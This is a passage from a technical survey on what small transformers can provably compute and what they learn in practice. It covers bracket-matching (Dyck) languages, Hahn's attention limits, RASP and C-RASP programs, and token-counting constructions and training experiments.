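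Yao and colleagues contrast the generator's memory with that of recurrent networks, which Hewitt and colleagues had proved must grow in proportion to D log k. A recurrent network has to keep the whole stack in its current state, while a transformer can look up open brackets at their earlier positions. This advantage applies only to memory per token, because a transformer also keeps a vector for each of the n tokens. Its numbers also need more bits as n grows, and its running time usually grows with n² instead of n.

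### What to look for in a trained network

If training leads to one of these algorithms, it should leave traces that an experimenter can check:

| Observation | Generator | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 1 | spread evenly over the prefix | on the nearest bracket on each side |
| Depth after layer 1 | readable at every position | not needed |
| Attention in later layers | stack-like in layer 2 | on the nearest unmatched brackets |
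| When pairs are resolved | at any depth in layer 2 | innermost pairs first, then one level per layer |
| Nesting beyond the limit | depths become hard to distinguish | outer pairs stay unmatched |

Some trained networks have too few layers to use the recognizer's method. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with up to ten levels of nesting, and the networks predicted distant closing brackets perfectly on new strings like those in training. The recognizer resolves one level per layer, so with two layers it would handle only two levels. Friedman and colleagues describe a solution that resembles the generator, in which the second layer attends to the most recent unmatched bracket.

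Being able to read depth from the first layer's output is weaker evidence. A causal head with nearly uniform attention outputs the depth divided by the position whenever its values distinguish opening from closing brackets, whether or not a later layer uses the result. The generator removes this division, so it leads to a stricter prediction that depth 2 should have the same representation after 10 brackets as after 500.

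Experimenters also have to agree on what depth means. Friedman and colleagues define it as Yao and colleagues do, which gives "(())" depths 1, 2, 1, 0. But Friedman and colleagues' table of examples gives each closing bracket the depth of its partner, so the depths become 1, 2, 2, 1. With these labels, a search for the same depth after a closing bracket would find the opening bracket that was just matched, not the one still open.

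Stack-like attention is more specific, but a network can solve the task without it, since some solutions for several bracket types use uniform attention in both layers. Changing the input or the network's internal values is a sharper test. The generator's scores depend on depth, position and whether a bracket opens or closes, but not on its type. Changing the outer pair of a string from round to square should therefore change the predicted closing bracket but not the attention. Replacing the depth vector at the end of "([()]" with the one for depth 2 should move attention from "(" to "[" and change the prediction from ")" to "]".

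## Proofs of what transformers can and cannot recognize

Yao and colleagues' recognizer for several bracket types needs another layer for every additional level of nesting. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable with hard attention, because Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads recognizes Dyck-1 or Dyck-2 at all lengths. The same is true of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s.

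### Hard attention and the symbols it ignores

In Hahn's theorem, each head copies from exactly one position, the leftmost if several tie for the highest score. If a head averaged over tied positions, equal scores would produce uniform attention, and the transformer could again use the counting method for Dyck-1. *The Transformer Cookbook* therefore treats "unique-hard" and "average-hard" attention as separate models.

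The proof fixes a few input symbols so that every head attends to them. For example, if a head scores every 1 above every 0, fixing the first bit to 1 makes the head copy from position 1 whatever the other bits are. Other heads give their highest scores to other symbols and positions, and a layer applies each head at all n positions, but Hahn uses a probabilistic argument to show that one small set of fixed symbols works for all of them. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining free symbols. One can treat that layer as a more elaborate embedding and repeat the argument for the next layer.

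After the last layer, the output depends on at most c free symbols, where c doesn't grow with n. The fixed symbols can be an arbitrarily small share of the string. The transformer therefore can't recognize parity, because flipping a free bit that the output doesn't depend on still changes the correct answer.

For Dyck-1, Hahn sets the first 20% of the string to opening brackets and the last 20% to closing brackets, then fixes at most another 10% to control where the network attends. Only a few of the remaining brackets then affect the output. The opening brackets at the start leave enough room to balance the string, and it can also be left unbalanced without changing those few brackets. The network gives both strings the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them.

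The theorem holds for any weights, precision and position embeddings. It does not apply to languages in which a few symbols can force a rejection. For example, a hard-attention head can check that a string consists only of 1s by looking for a 0. Similarly, D + 1 opening brackets in a row always break the depth limit of a bounded Dyck language, so the theorem does not contradict the recognizer for Dyck-(k,D).

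### Soft attention and the loss of confidence

Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so a head never ignores a symbol completely. But it can't give a single position much weight in a long string either, unless the scores grow. If all scores lie between −A and A, one position receives at most

e²ᴬ / (n − 1)

of the attention. With A = 2, that is about 5% of the weight at a length of 1000 and 0.05% at a length of 100,000.

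Hahn follows this bound through all the layers. The network reads out its answer at the last symbol, and changing any other single symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The constant depends on the weights and the number of layers. The result assumes that the weights are the same at all lengths, that the embeddings are bounded, and that the other operations are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning they magnify differences by at most a fixed factor.

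The prefixes "[()()…()" and "(()()…()" differ only in their first symbol, but the next closing bracket must be "]" for the first and ")" for the second. As the strings get longer, the network's predictions for them become almost the same, so it cannot predict both brackets well. Hahn measures the effect with cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, which is 1 bit for a fair guess between two options. On parity, a network's cross-entropy approaches that of guessing. On Dyck-2 strings from a simple random grammar, it stays a fixed amount above the best possible value.

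This problem remains even with a depth limit, because the two prefixes above never nest more than two deep. Yao and colleagues' generator avoids the problem by using hard attention in the second layer, or a softmax whose scores grow with length.

Hahn's result for soft attention limits a transformer's confidence but doesn't rule out perfect accuracy, since a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5000001 is still correct. Hahn explains that a stronger result would be difficult because a proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a long-standing open problem in complexity theory. He also notes that his limits are asymptotic. For any maximum input length, one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length, but it needs more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum rises.

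### Exact networks with little confidence

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a soft-attention transformer can solve parity exactly. Their two-layer network places a special token at position 0 and uses two position features, i/n and a number that alternates between +1 and −1. It works as follows:

1. Uniform attention computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s.
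2. The MLP at each position i compares i/n with k/n and writes a mark of size 1/n if i = k.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

For a string of even length n with k 1s, the final score is 2·tanh(c)/n² if k is odd and −2·tanh(c)/n² if k is even, where c > 0 sets how strongly the heads' attention is weighted toward their positions. With c = 1, a string with an odd number of 1s gets a probability of about 0.52 at n = 4 and 0.5000004 at n = 1000. The network classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1000. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later construction with three layers.

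Layer normalization can restore the model's confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that keeps only the final score and its negative, which normalization then scales to a fixed size. This operation isn't Lipschitz-continuous, because it turns tiny differences around zero into large ones, so Hahn's bound no longer applies. The bound applies again if normalization includes the usual small constant. In their measurements with the constant, cross-entropy improved but still rose with string length.

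Chiang and Cholak tried many training settings, but none of their trained transformers learned parity. They also started from their exact solution and varied the one weight that computes k/n. The cross-entropy oscillated so rapidly as this weight changed that even a small error in it would make the solution hard to recover by gradient descent, the usual training method.

Trained transformers did learn a simpler language, the strings that begin with 1, but they generalized poorly to longer inputs. After training on strings of length 10, they were hardly better than chance at length 1000, because attention on the first symbol was too diluted. Multiplying all attention scores by log n, where n is the input length, solved the problem. A score of 1 then contributes e^(log n) = n to the softmax, which is enough to balance the n − 1 other positions. Finding the first bracket in "[()()…()" is a similar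 problem, so the same dilution could affect bracket matching.

Chiang and Cholak conclude that recognizing a language, doing so with low cross-entropy and learning to do so are three separate questions. Their parity network recognizes the language, but with high cross-entropy. Adding layer normalization lowers the cross-entropy, but training still doesn't produce such a network.

### Programs and logics for transformers

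Theorists have looked for programming languages and logics that describe whole classes of transformers, rather than studying the weights of one network at a time. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one such language, RASP. A RASP program selects which positions each position reads from, averages the values at those positions, and applies ordinary functions at each position. These steps correspond to attention scores, attention outputs and MLPs, respectively.

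Parity is easy to write in RASP, but Chiang and Cholak explain why a RASP program doesn't guarantee that a transformer can do the same computation. RASP can average over exactly the selected positions, while softmax always gives some weight to the others. RASP also allows position-wise functions that an MLP may not be able to compute. Later dialects of RASP are more restricted so that theorists can prove exact correspondences with transformers.

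In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) study B-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which every value is true or false. They prove that it recognizes the same languages as transformers with unique-hard attention, no position embeddings and a strict mask, which prevents a position from attending to itself. These are exactly the star-free languages, the regular languages that can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without the repetition operator. They include the language of repeated "ab" but not the language of strings made up only of an even number of a's.

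The bounded Dyck languages are star-free. Yang, Chiang and Angluin write a B-RASP program for Dyck-(1,2) that matches pairs from the inside out, and note that the method extends to Dyck-(k,D). Unbounded Dyck languages aren't regular, so they aren't star-free either, which agrees with Hahn's result.

The same work shows that masked hard-attention networks can recognize Dyck-(k,2) with a constant number of bits per value. This contradicts Yao and colleagues, who stated that the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to log n for any hard-attention network. Yang, Chiang and Angluin report that one of Yao's co-authors agreed that a lemma behind the claim is false. The hand-written recognizer needs growing precision for its position embedding i/n, which masking makes unnecessary.

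The kind of mask matters, though. Ordinary transformers let each position attend to itself. Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that with such a mask, hard attention without position embeddings recognizes only those star-free languages in which doubling a symbol never changes whether a string belongs to the language. This excludes every Dyck language, bounded or not, since "()" is valid and "(()" is not.

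A broader limit covers softmax transformers whose precision, in bits, is proportional to log n. According to *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that first-order logic with majority can express everything these transformers compute. This logic can describe positions and their order, and can state that a property holds at more than half of all positions. The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that a transformer exists for every formula.

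### C-RASP and what it can count

C-RASP, Yang and Chiang's counting language, can express less than first-order logic with majority. In this version of their Dyck-1 program, #[P] at position i means the number of positions up to and including i where P is true:

```
open       := #[ "(" ]
close      := #[ ")" ]
bad        := open < close
violations := #[ bad ]
accept     := (open = close) and (violations = 0)
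```

The program's answer is the value of "accept" at the last position. Its nesting depth is 2 because "violations" counts positions where a comparison of other counts holds. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that C-RASP programs of nesting depth k recognize exactly the same languages as k-layer transformers with softmax attention, a causal mask, a start token and no position embeddings. These transformers round every number to a fixed precision except the sums inside attention. Hahn's bound on soft attention doesn't cover them because rounding is not continuous.

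One layer isn't enough to recognize Dyck-1 in this model. A depth-1 program can compare the total counts and check the last symbol, but it can't use any other information about order. So it must give "()()" and ")(()" the same answer, because both have two brackets of each kind and end in ")".

Bounded Dyck languages with several bracket types also have C-RASP programs. For each level up to the maximum depth D, the program counts how many brackets of each type have opened and closed at that level. Only one bracket can be open at a level at a time, so if the depths are correct, a type error occurs exactly when more brackets of some type have closed at a level than have opened there. In "([)]", for example, a round bracket closes at level 2, where only a square one has opened.

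To predict the next bracket, the program finds the bracket type with one more opening bracket than closing brackets at the current level. This takes two nested counts, one for the depth and one for the brackets at each level, so two layers are enough. The network can use uniform attention throughout, so it doesn't need stack-like attention.

This program needs more counts as D grows, so it doesn't work for unbounded Dyck-2. Neither the program nor the equivalence theorem shows whether another C-RASP program would work. Yao and colleagues' extension of their generator to unlimited depth doesn't show this either, because that network receives n as an input and uses hard attention.

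These results depend on exact sums inside attention. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang leave these sums unrounded because, as Merrill and Sabharwal had pointed out, the attention weights in a long enough string would otherwise all round to zero. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) studies a fragment called C-RASP₊, which can count only up to a threshold. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof from the same year that this fragment is equivalent to fixed-precision transformers.

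Comparing counts with thresholds is not enough to match brackets. In a long row of "()" pairs, every count that keeps growing eventually passes its threshold, and adding one more ")" at the end then doesn't change the program's output. So no C-RASP₊ program can accept "()()…()" and reject "()()…())" at all lengths, which means C-RASP₊ cannot recognize even Dyck-(1,1). C-RASP₊ has no access to positions, so this limit applies to networks without position embeddings.

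The table shows which languages each kind of transformer can recognize at all lengths:

| Kind of transformer | Dyck-1 | Dyck-(2,D) | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard attention with a strict mask or the position i/n | no | yes | no |
| Unique-hard attention with an ordinary mask and no positions | no | no | no |
| Softmax, rounding except inside attention, no positions | yes | yes | not settled by these theorems |
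| Softmax, rounding everywhere, no positions | no | no | no |
| Softmax with fixed weights and only Lipschitz-continuous operations | not with steady confidence | not with steady confidence | not with steady confidence |

### More layers and longer inputs

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang also prove that every additional layer makes these transformers more powerful. Their test languages consist of alternating blocks of a's and b's. L₃, for example, contains strings with a block of a's, then b's, then a's, such as "aabbba". A program needs nesting depth k to recognize Lₖ.

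The proof represents each string as a path in a plane that goes one step right for each a and one step up for each b. A comparison of two counts splits the plane along a straight line. Within a suitable rectangle, none of the innermost comparisons changes its truth value. Fixing the parts of the path outside the rectangle turns these comparisons into constants, so the program loses one level of nesting. Repeating this eventually leaves a program of depth 1, which can't detect the order of the symbols inside the rectangle, even though membership in the language still depends on that order. Like Hahn's proof, this one removes one layer at a time by fixing part of the input. A version of the theorem with different test languages also covers sine and cosine position embeddings and two other common position encodings.

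To test the theory, the same researchers trained transformers with one to ten layers on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400. They used next-symbol prediction, which is slightly easier than recognition, so the theory predicts that k layers are enough for Lₖ₊₂ but not for Lₖ₊₃. One-layer networks scored 100% on L₃ and 22% on L₄, and two-layer networks scored 100% on L₄ and 51% on L₅. The boundary was less sharp in deeper networks. Seven layers reached 77% on L₁₀, which should require eight, and ten layers reached only 62% on L₁₂, for which ten should be enough.

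These experiments bear on a conjecture about length generalization, which states that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the conjecture to Zhou and colleagues (2024) and to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. It is plausible because one short program handles all lengths, whereas a table of memorized cases would have to grow.

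The choice of RASP dialect matters, since parity has an easy RASP program but transformers fail to learn it. C-RASP is a more promising candidate, and the block languages fit the conjecture well up to moderate depth. Dyck-(2,3) also has a C-RASP program, of the kind described above, but even the best transformer that Butoi and colleagues trained on it made errors on longer strings. Their networks used sine and cosine position embeddings, which plain C-RASP doesn't include, so the result doesn't clearly refute the conjecture. It does show that having a C-RASP program doesn't guarantee length generalization in every common transformer design.

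### Using the theorems as a check

An explanation of a trained network describes a procedure that the network supposedly carries out. If that procedure would recognize a language that a theorem shows the architecture can't recognize, the network can't be carrying it out exactly. It must use a shortcut that fails beyond some length, depth or precision.

The proofs also suggest which strings might expose the shortcut. To test whether a one-layer network checks the order of brackets in Dyck-1, an experimenter can compare its answers on longer versions of "()()" and ")(()" with equal bracket counts and the same last symbol. Long, deeply nested strings are the natural test of a claim that single-position attention implements a full stack, because Hahn's theorem guarantees errors there.

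This check works only if the theorem's assumptions match the network. Hahn's theorem for hard attention would wrongly rule out Chiang and Cholak's parity network, which uses uniform attention to read every bit. Position embeddings, the mask and the small constant in layer normalization can also change which languages a transformer can recognize. Even when the assumptions match, a network that provably can't recognize a language at all lengths may still do well on the lengths in a test, so the seven-layer networks that reached 77% on L₁₀ don't contradict the depth hierarchy.

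Possibility proofs support much weaker conclusions about trained networks. Huang and colleagues point out that proofs that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations do not show that trained models do so. Parity has an exact construction that training failed to find. Bounded Dyck-2 has at least three such constructions, based respectively on stack-like attention, matching from the inside out, and separate counts for each level. The proofs don't show which of these, if any, a network has learned.

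## Training many small models to build histograms

Behrens and colleagues wrote constructions for the histogram task and also trained thousands of small networks on it, so what is provably possible can be compared directly with what networks learn. Unlike Dyck-1, the task requires each position to count only the tokens that match its own. In [A, B, D, D, B, B], the second position has to count only Bs and the third only Ds.

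As with depth, a transformer can't update a running count from token to token within one layer. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) notes that a literal running counter needs one layer each time it passes the count to the next token. A small network has to count in parallel instead. In an early attempt, *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) reported that a standard one-layer encoder could not learn to do this, but Behrens and colleagues later found one-layer networks that can.

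Four sizes matter:

- T, the number of different tokens in the alphabet
- L, the length of the sequence, which is the same in training and testing
- d, the number of entries in each embedding vector
- p, the number of hidden units in the MLP, which are the values that pass through ReLU

The networks have one head and no position embeddings or layer normalization. They are classifiers, with one output score for each possible count from 1 to L. The simplest case is d ≥ T, where all T embeddings can be perpendicular to one another. A weighted sum of tokens then keeps each token's contribution separate.

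### Relation-based counting

In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens. If different tokens have perpendicular embeddings of length 1, the dot product of two embeddings is 1 for equal tokens and 0 for different ones, so attention scores can identify equal tokens directly.

With softmax, the network also needs a start token to make the average depend on the count. Suppose that only the start token and the tokens equal to B receive weight, and that they all receive the same amount. In [A, B, D, D, B, B], the head at a B then spreads its weight over four tokens, so the start token's share is 1/4, which encodes a count of 3. The other tokens work the same way:

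| Token | Count | Start token's share, ideal | Start token's share in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.26 |
| D | 2 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| B | 3 | 1/4 | 0.20 |

The last column comes from the construction by Behrens and colleagues. They set the start token's embedding to the sum of all the token embeddings, so that its score with every token is 1, the same as the score between equal tokens. Different tokens score 0, which still gives them some weight after softmax. For a token that occurs k times, the start token's share is

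e / ((k + 1)e + L − k)

where e is Euler's number. These shares are closer together than the ideal ones, but they are all different, and they don't depend on which other tokens are in the sequence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found counting rules that use the start token in this way in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

A single hidden unit can measure the start token's share, so p = 1 is enough. The output layer can then turn that number into a choice among L counts using L straight lines, one for each count. For example, if the hidden unit holds the count x, the output for answer c can be c·x − c²/2. At x = 3, the first four answers score 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so the network chooses 3. The same method works for the start token's share, with the lines crossing at different points.

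Without softmax, the attention weights don't have to sum to one, and the start token becomes unnecessary. Behrens and colleagues add the same tag to every token, a vector that is the sum of all T perpendicular embeddings. The product of two tagged embeddings is T + 3 for equal tokens and T + 2 for different ones. With four possible tokens and the six-token example above, a B gives weight 7 to each of the three Bs and weight 6 to each of the other three tokens. The hidden unit measures only the tag, scaled so that each token contributes exactly its weight, for a total of 21 + 18 = 39. The residual connection adds the token's own embedding, which raises the total to 40. The unit then subtracts a constant, 1 + L(T + 2) = 37, which leaves the count, 3. The constant depends on the sequence length L, so these parameters work for only one length.

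### Inventory-based counting

The tag fails if the network has softmax but no start token. Every token contains the tag, so an average of tokens contains the same amount of it whatever the counts are. Behrens and colleagues use a different strategy for this case, called inventory-based counting. The attention layer can mix the whole sequence, and the MLP has one hidden unit for each token in the alphabet, which looks up that token's share of the mix.

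For [A, B, D, D, B, B] with the alphabet A, B, C, D, uniform attention gives every position the same vector of shares:

(1/6, 1/2, 0, 1/3)

At a B, the residual connection adds 1 to the second entry. The hidden units subtract 1 from every entry and apply ReLU:

(1/6, 3/2, 0, 1/3) → (0, 1/2, 0, 0)

Only the unit for B stays active, and multiplying its value by L = 6 gives the count. At a D, the same operations leave only the unit for D active, with the value 1/3. So the MLP does the comparison, after the attention layer has added up the tokens.

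This strategy doesn't need attention scores that depend on the tokens. Behrens and colleagues therefore also studied "linear mixing", in which the attention weights are a learned table with one entry for each pair of positions, the same for every input. Together, the constructions give these sizes for perpendicular embeddings:

| Mixing of tokens | Start token | Strategy | Sufficient d | Sufficient p |
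|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without softmax | optional | relation-based | T | 1 |
| Attention with softmax | yes | relation-based | T | 1 |
| Attention with softmax | no | inventory-based | T | T |
| Linear mixing, with or without softmax | no | inventory-based | T | T |

The one-layer, one-head version of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's RASP program for this task uses a start token. The table shows that a transformer can do without one by dropping softmax or using a larger MLP. The sizes are sufficient, but Behrens and colleagues don't prove that smaller networks must fail. Their evidence for that is the argument about averages and their training results.

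### The training sweep

Behrens and colleagues trained networks with T = 32 and L = 10. They compared six designs: attention, attention with a start token, and linear mixing, each with and without softmax. For both d and p, they used 14 values between 1 and 128, and they trained five networks for every combination, 5,880 in total. They trained each network for 500 rounds, with 10,000 new sequences per round, and then tested it on 3,000 sequences. They sampled the sequences so that all counts were about equally common, because drawing ten tokens uniformly at random from 32 would produce few high counts.

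For d ≥ T, accuracy rose about where the constructions predict. Networks with a start token came close to 100% whenever d was greater than T. Without a start token, networks that also lacked softmax did about as well with one hidden unit, but those with softmax approached 100% only when both d and the number of hidden units, p, reached about T. One such network with d = p = 32 scored 99.47%.

The pattern was largely the same for alphabets of 15 and 64 tokens. Two-layer networks succeeded and failed at nearly the same values of d and p, with slightly more combinations that worked. Sequence length made a bigger difference, and at L = 30 accuracy was far below what the constructions allow, even for networks that were large enough. Behrens and colleagues had kept the amount of training the same, and they suspect that the greater number of possible inputs made optimization harder. The constructions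 are a good guide to which small networks succeed on short sequences, but a network can have enough dimensions and hidden units and still not learn the task.

### What the learned weights show

Accuracy at the predicted sizes is indirect evidence, so Behrens and colleagues also examined individual networks. They chose the best network with softmax, a start token and p = 2, which had d = 45 and an accuracy of 99.9%. Its weight on the start token varied with the count of the current token, as in relation-based counting. They then fed the MLP alone artificial mixtures of the start token and two letters. The predicted count changed with the amount of start token but hardly at all with the choice of letters.

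Unlike in the construction, attention in this network put little weight on equal tokens and more on different ones. This also works when the length is fixed. If the start token and the different tokens receive equal weight and the equal tokens receive none, the start token's share is 1/(L − k + 1), which is 1/6 for A, 1/5 for D and 1/4 for B in the six-token example. The share therefore rises with the count, whereas in the construction it falls. Someone looking for a head that attends to equal tokens would have missed this solution, although it uses the same comparison.

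A network with linear mixing, softmax and d = p = 64 reached 100% accuracy. Each position gave itself a weight of about 0.16 and every other position about 0.09, so the mixing was nearly uniform. Behrens and colleagues fed mixtures of three letters to the network's MLP and varied which letter came through the residual connection. The prediction depended mainly on that letter's share of the mixture, as inventory-based counting requires.

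In the network with softmax and no start token, attention distinguished equal tokens from different ones, but the MLP also looked up the share of the current letter. An attention map that highlights equal tokens therefore doesn't prove that a network uses relation-based counting.

When p ≥ T, some designs can use either strategy, and the weights don't clearly show which one they learned. Behrens and colleagues measured how many independent directions the first MLP matrix responds to. In networks that can use only the inventory, 32 directions stood out, one for each token. In networks that can use both strategies, one direction was often much stronger than the rest, but strength still dropped slightly after the 32nd. These networks may combine the strategies. The evidence about mechanisms comes from far fewer networks than the accuracy results, and Behrens and colleagues chose some of them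 for their high accuracy.

### When embeddings overlap

If d is smaller than T, the embeddings can't all be perpendicular. The overlap of two embeddings is their dot product, which can be positive or negative, so a D that overlaps with B slightly raises or lowers B's share in an inventory. Because counts are whole numbers, the network fails only when these errors are large enough to make one count look like another.

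Let M be the size of the largest overlap, positive or negative, between any two different tokens. With linear mixing and L = 10, a token that occurs once can appear to have a count as high as 1 + 9M, because each of the nine other tokens adds at most M. A token that occurs twice can appear to have a count as low as 2 − 8M. The two ranges don't overlap if 17M < 1. By the Welch bound, a geometric limit on how small the overlaps can be, 32 vectors need at least 29 dimensions to meet this condition, so tolerating errors in the counts saves at most three of the 32 dimensions needed for zero overlap.

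Attention without softmax can work with a smaller d if p = T. The overlap enters twice, once in the attention weight and once when the MLP measures the share, so the error from each token is at most M². The condition becomes 9M² < 1, or M < 1/3, and the Welch bound then allows d = 8. (Behrens and colleagues give 7, but their formula rounds up to 8.) Behrens and colleagues built an exact solution with d = 12. Squared errors are never negative, so they can only raise a count, and as expected, the networks trained with this design tended to overcount when d was small.

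Softmax can reduce the errors much further, since larger scores make the weight on different tokens as small as desired. With a start token and p = 1, Behrens and colleagues use the binary digits of each token's number as its embedding, which requires

d = ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding up. For T = 32 this is 8, although they again give 7. The smallest trained networks that solved the task were close to this size. Training also adapted the embeddings to the lack of space, because networks with random embeddings that stayed fixed during training did worse when d < T, especially in this design.

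Behrens and colleagues state the same condition for softmax without a start token and with p = T, but the argument doesn't carry over directly. If softmax puts all the weight on equal tokens, the head produces the same output for one B as for three. The scores would have to be large enough to suppress the errors but small enough to preserve the count.

With a start token, even d = 4 is in principle enough for any alphabet. The tokens lie close together on an arc, and very large scores separate them. Behrens and colleagues wrote such a network by hand for T = 32 and L = 10, but none of their training runs produced one. They suggest that it is hard to learn because it needs extreme numerical precision.

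### Vocabulary size and embedding dimension

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) independently studied how a growing vocabulary affects counting. In their main task, the network reports only how often the last token occurs. They describe two solutions that closely match the two strategies. Their "Histogram" solution is an inventory that requires d ≥ T. When T is at least 2d, overlaps cause errors of order √L on some inputs. Their "CountAttend" solution attends only to tokens equal to the last one and works whenever d is larger than about log T. Instead of a start token, it uses a position embedding to mark the last token, and the marked position receives 1/k of the attention if the token occurs k times.

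Yehudai and colleagues prove that the MLP in CountAttend needs a number of hidden units proportional to L, whereas Behrens and colleagues need only one because they use a different output. Yehudai and colleagues ask for the count as a number, so the MLP has to convert 1/k to k, which takes more hidden units as the range grows, just like recovering a position from 1/t. Behrens and colleagues ask for a choice among L classes, so the model can do the conversion by choosing the highest of L straight lines. The output layer then grows with L instead of the MLP. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* considers a model without an MLP, in which softmax attention with only a linear readout can't count unless the size of its weights grows with the length.

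Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit for any number of layers. They consider sequences in which N copies of one token precede a final token. If the final token is the same as the others, its count is N + 1, and otherwise it is 1. When many tokens share a small space, two of them must have similar embeddings, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the input although it changes the answer by N. For some sequence, the error is therefore at least

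N/2 − K·R / (T^(1/d) − 1)

where R is the maximum length of an embedding and K limits how much the whole network can magnify a difference. As the vocabulary grows, so does T^(1/d), which makes the subtracted term smaller and the guaranteed error larger. (Yehudai and colleagues' explanation says that T^(1/d) approaches 1, which is what happens when d grows.)

This bound does not change sharply at d = T, which they describe as the point of a sharp transition. With T = 512 and N = 100, the bound is 50 − 2.1KR for d = 16 and 50 − 9.8KR for d = 64. For d = 64, it no longer rules anything out once KR exceeds about 5. The threshold at d = T applies to the Histogram solution, and a network can avoid it by using attention to select equal tokens.

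A second task is to report the count of the most frequent token. For this task, there is a limit on how small a one-layer network can be, whatever the size of its weights. Suppose no token repeats within either half of a sequence. The highest count is then 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. A one-layer network has to decide between these at the last position, where the attention heads can bring only a limited number of bits about the first half. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that the product of the dimension, the number of heads and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of T and L. The argument doesn't extend to deeper networks, because their first layer can spread information over all positions.

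To test the theory, they trained networks with d = 16, 32 and 64 on sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, with vocabularies from 16 to 512 and five runs for each setting. They measured the average error relative to the expected count. Errors rose with the vocabulary until the networks did no better than always guessing the average count. Larger embeddings, more layers and more heads delayed this. The results support a link between dimension and vocabulary, but the errors rose gradually, with no jump at d = T.

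Enlarging the vocabulary crowded the embeddings, but it also made repeated tokens rarer, because Yehudai and colleagues drew tokens uniformly. It also left fewer training examples for each token. Every network trained on about 1.5 million sequences with one queried token each, so each token was the query about 96,000 times when T was 16 but only 3,000 times when T was 512. Some of the decline could therefore come from having fewer examples of each token. The sweep by Behrens and colleagues avoids the first problem because its sampling method keeps the counts evenly distributed.

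### Longer sequences

Yehudai and colleagues trained another set of networks on sequences of length 50 with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, then tested them on sequences of up to 400 tokens. Errors rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than 50. The networks had a separately learned embedding for each position, and training never adjusted the embeddings beyond position 50, so these errors aren't good evidence about the counting method. The same problem affects new tokens. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the learned token embeddings with fixed random vectors or with a continuous representation of each token's number, the networks could count tokens they hadn't seen in training.

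Removing position embeddings doesn't solve the problem either. Without them or a start token, attention gives the same output for a sequence and two copies of it in a row, even though every count has doubled. The inventory in Behrens and colleagues' construction avoids this only because L is fixed. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), a broader study of counting, found that transformers with one or two layers struggled to count beyond the training range. Four-layer transformers succeeded, but different forms of counting needed different kinds of position embedding.

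### Positional and semantic solutions

So far, the design of the network has mostly determined the strategy. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* that a single design can implement two different solutions to the histogram task. They used a one-layer network with softmax, position embeddings and layer normalization, on sequences of length 15 drawn from 15 tokens.

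Cui and colleagues first restricted the attention scores by fixing some weights at zero during training. The scores could depend only on positions in one version (positional) and only on tokens in the other (semantic). Averaged over ten runs, both versions reached about 99.9% accuracy on new sequences. The researchers then removed the restriction, added a little random noise to the weights and continued training. The weights moved only about 0.6 in the positional version and 0.5 in the semantic one, compared with about 160 in the first stage, and the attention patterns stayed the same. Each solution was therefore stable even when training could have turned it into the other.

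In the positional solution, attention was almost the same for every input. Each position gave extra weight to itself, and the MLP did the counting, as in an inventory. The extra weight probably lets the MLP identify the token whose share it should look up, because the network as described has no residual connection around attention. In the semantic solution, equal tokens attended more to each other. But as with the softmax network described above, this pattern alone doesn't show how the MLP obtained the count.

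A similar pattern appeared in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), which trained a two-layer network to read 16 tokens and then write their counts one after another. In the first layer, each output position attended mainly to the input token whose count it had to report. No other attention pattern was clear and consistent across runs, so the attention patterns show how the network found each token but not how the network counted. Early in training, the network wrote the same count at nearly every position.

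Cui and colleagues also asked which kind of solution fits the training data better, using a simpler problem that they could analyse mathematically. Its inputs are sequences of two random vectors, and the correct output depends partly on position and partly on content. The solution with the lowest training error is positional when there are few training examples relative to the embedding dimension, and becomes semantic above a certain number of examples. They didn't derive this switch for the histogram task. Even in the simpler problem, training doesn't always find the solution with the lowest error. Runs from random starting weights reached either solution or got stuck in another one.

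## Early evidence from accuracy and attention maps

In 2020 and 2021, researchers made the first attempts to find a known algorithm in transformers trained on brackets. In three studies, they trained small networks and tested them on longer strings, and in two of the three they also looked at where the attention fell. They never altered a trained network's internal values to see whether its output changed. They used next-bracket prediction in every study but didn't always score it the same way, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

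### A start token and a stack-like head

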